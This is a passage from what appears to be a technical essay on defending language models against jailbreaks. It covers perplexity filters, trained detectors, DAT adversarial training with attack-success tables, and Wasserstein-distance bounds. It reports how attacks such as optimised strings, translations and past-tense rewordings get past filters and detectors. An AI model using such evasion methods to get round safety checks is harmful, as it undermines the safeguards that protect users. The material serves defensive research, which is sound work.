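The filter's distribution also has to match the baseline. Boreiko and colleagues built their filter from an officially English-only collection of text, then translated their 300 requests into other languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, 26.3% in Spanish, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. The requests were harmful, but the filter is meant to measure fluency rather than content, so these rejections count as false alarms. Such a filter enforces a ball around the wrong baseline for a service with many Finnish users.

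The operator could use the target model's own probabilities instead. In another test on 50 requests, the strongest attack still succeeded 62% of the time, the same as against the token-pair filter, but it took about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computation gives a false sense of security, which seems right for an attacker with a reasonable budget.

Trained detectors have a similar trade-off. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four they tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful prompts did not look harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many more ordinary prompts. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

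### A broader baseline

A designer can also add likely attacks to the baseline instead of forcing attackers towards it. If these attacks make up a share w of the new baseline, an attacker who sends only them, in the same proportions, is ln(1/w) nats away. With w at 1%, a radius of 4.6 nats is enough to include this attacker, but a ball that large also contains attackers who can make any other 1% event certain. Raising w to 50% reduces the required radius to 0.69 nats, but half of the supposedly normal traffic then consists of attacks. In the lock example, adding burglars at that rate lowers the average value of the permissive answer to 0.49 and that of the cautious answer to 0.79, even at radius zero. The assistant would therefore be cautious with everyone, although 99% of its real users are not burglars.

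In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tried a broader set of training prompts. They argue that small, fixed sets of harmful prompts omit many natural rewordings, such as a request in the past tense or in another language. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. It then trains the defender on those prompts while an attacker perturbs their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in percent.

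| Training | Success of optimised strings | Success of diffusion-written prompts | Success of at least one of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Fixed prompts, perturbed embeddings | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Broader prompts and perturbed embeddings protect against different attacks, and the model needed both. On Llama, training on perturbed embeddings reduced helpfulness, and broadening the prompts did not reduce it further. On Qwen2.5 14B, broadening the prompts lowered the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 93% to 18%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 54.4% to 46.4%. The test somewhat favours DAT, because the same method produced its training prompts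 and the diffusion-written attacks.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the absolute loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts are within an average total variation ε of the natural prompts for each harmful answer, then the expected loss on natural prompts differs from the expected loss on generated ones by at most 2Mε. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 0.5. Two distributions over long texts can easily be that far apart, since small differences at each token add up. The bound also applies to the average natural prompt, not to one that an attacker has picked. The experiments kept only the 16 most effective of every 1,000 generated prompts, so the training distribution was not the one in the theorem.

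### Distances in meaning

The divergences used so far compare only the probabilities of outcomes, so they treat a new wording of a familiar request in the same way as gibberish. The Wasserstein distance also measures how far apart the outcomes are. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. For prompts, the designer could measure distance between embeddings of whole sentences, which place texts with similar meanings close together. The simplest version is

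W(q, p) = smallest average distance between paired prompts from q and p

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. An attacker who rewords every prompt and moves each by 0.02 is at most 0.02 from the baseline, even if nobody has ever used the new wording. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include new attacks without including every possible prompt at the same cost.

Kuhn and colleagues show that if the defender's value changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attacker in this ball of radius ρ can lower the average by at most L × ρ. With L = 2 and ρ = 0.05, an average of 0.972 could fall no lower than 0.872. But if moving a prompt by 0.01 can turn a safe refusal worth 1 into a harmful answer worth 0, L is at least 100. The bound on the loss is then at least 5 for the same ρ, which guarantees nothing. The success of past-tense rewordings suggests that language models can change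 their answers this abruptly.

A Wasserstein ball around total traffic does not solve the problem of the single malicious sender either. If one prompt in 10,000 moves by 5 units, the average distance rises by only 0.0005. The designer can instead limit how far each prompt can move. Training on perturbed embeddings is an attempt to defend against attackers limited in this way.

The second row of the DAT table shows how much the outcome then depends on the embedding. The model withstood 96% of the optimised strings but only 12% of the diffusion-written prompts. Hu and colleagues limited only the number of search steps and set no radius, so a small radius does not explain this gap. The perturbations change the embedding of each token in a fixed prompt, whereas a natural rewording can change which tokens appear and how many there are.

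A sentence embedding might place a translation next to the original, but an attacker could look for harmful prompts that it places far from all known ones. Harmless prompts that it places close to harmful ones would also make the defender too cautious. No embedding can separate the senders in the lock example, because their texts are identical.
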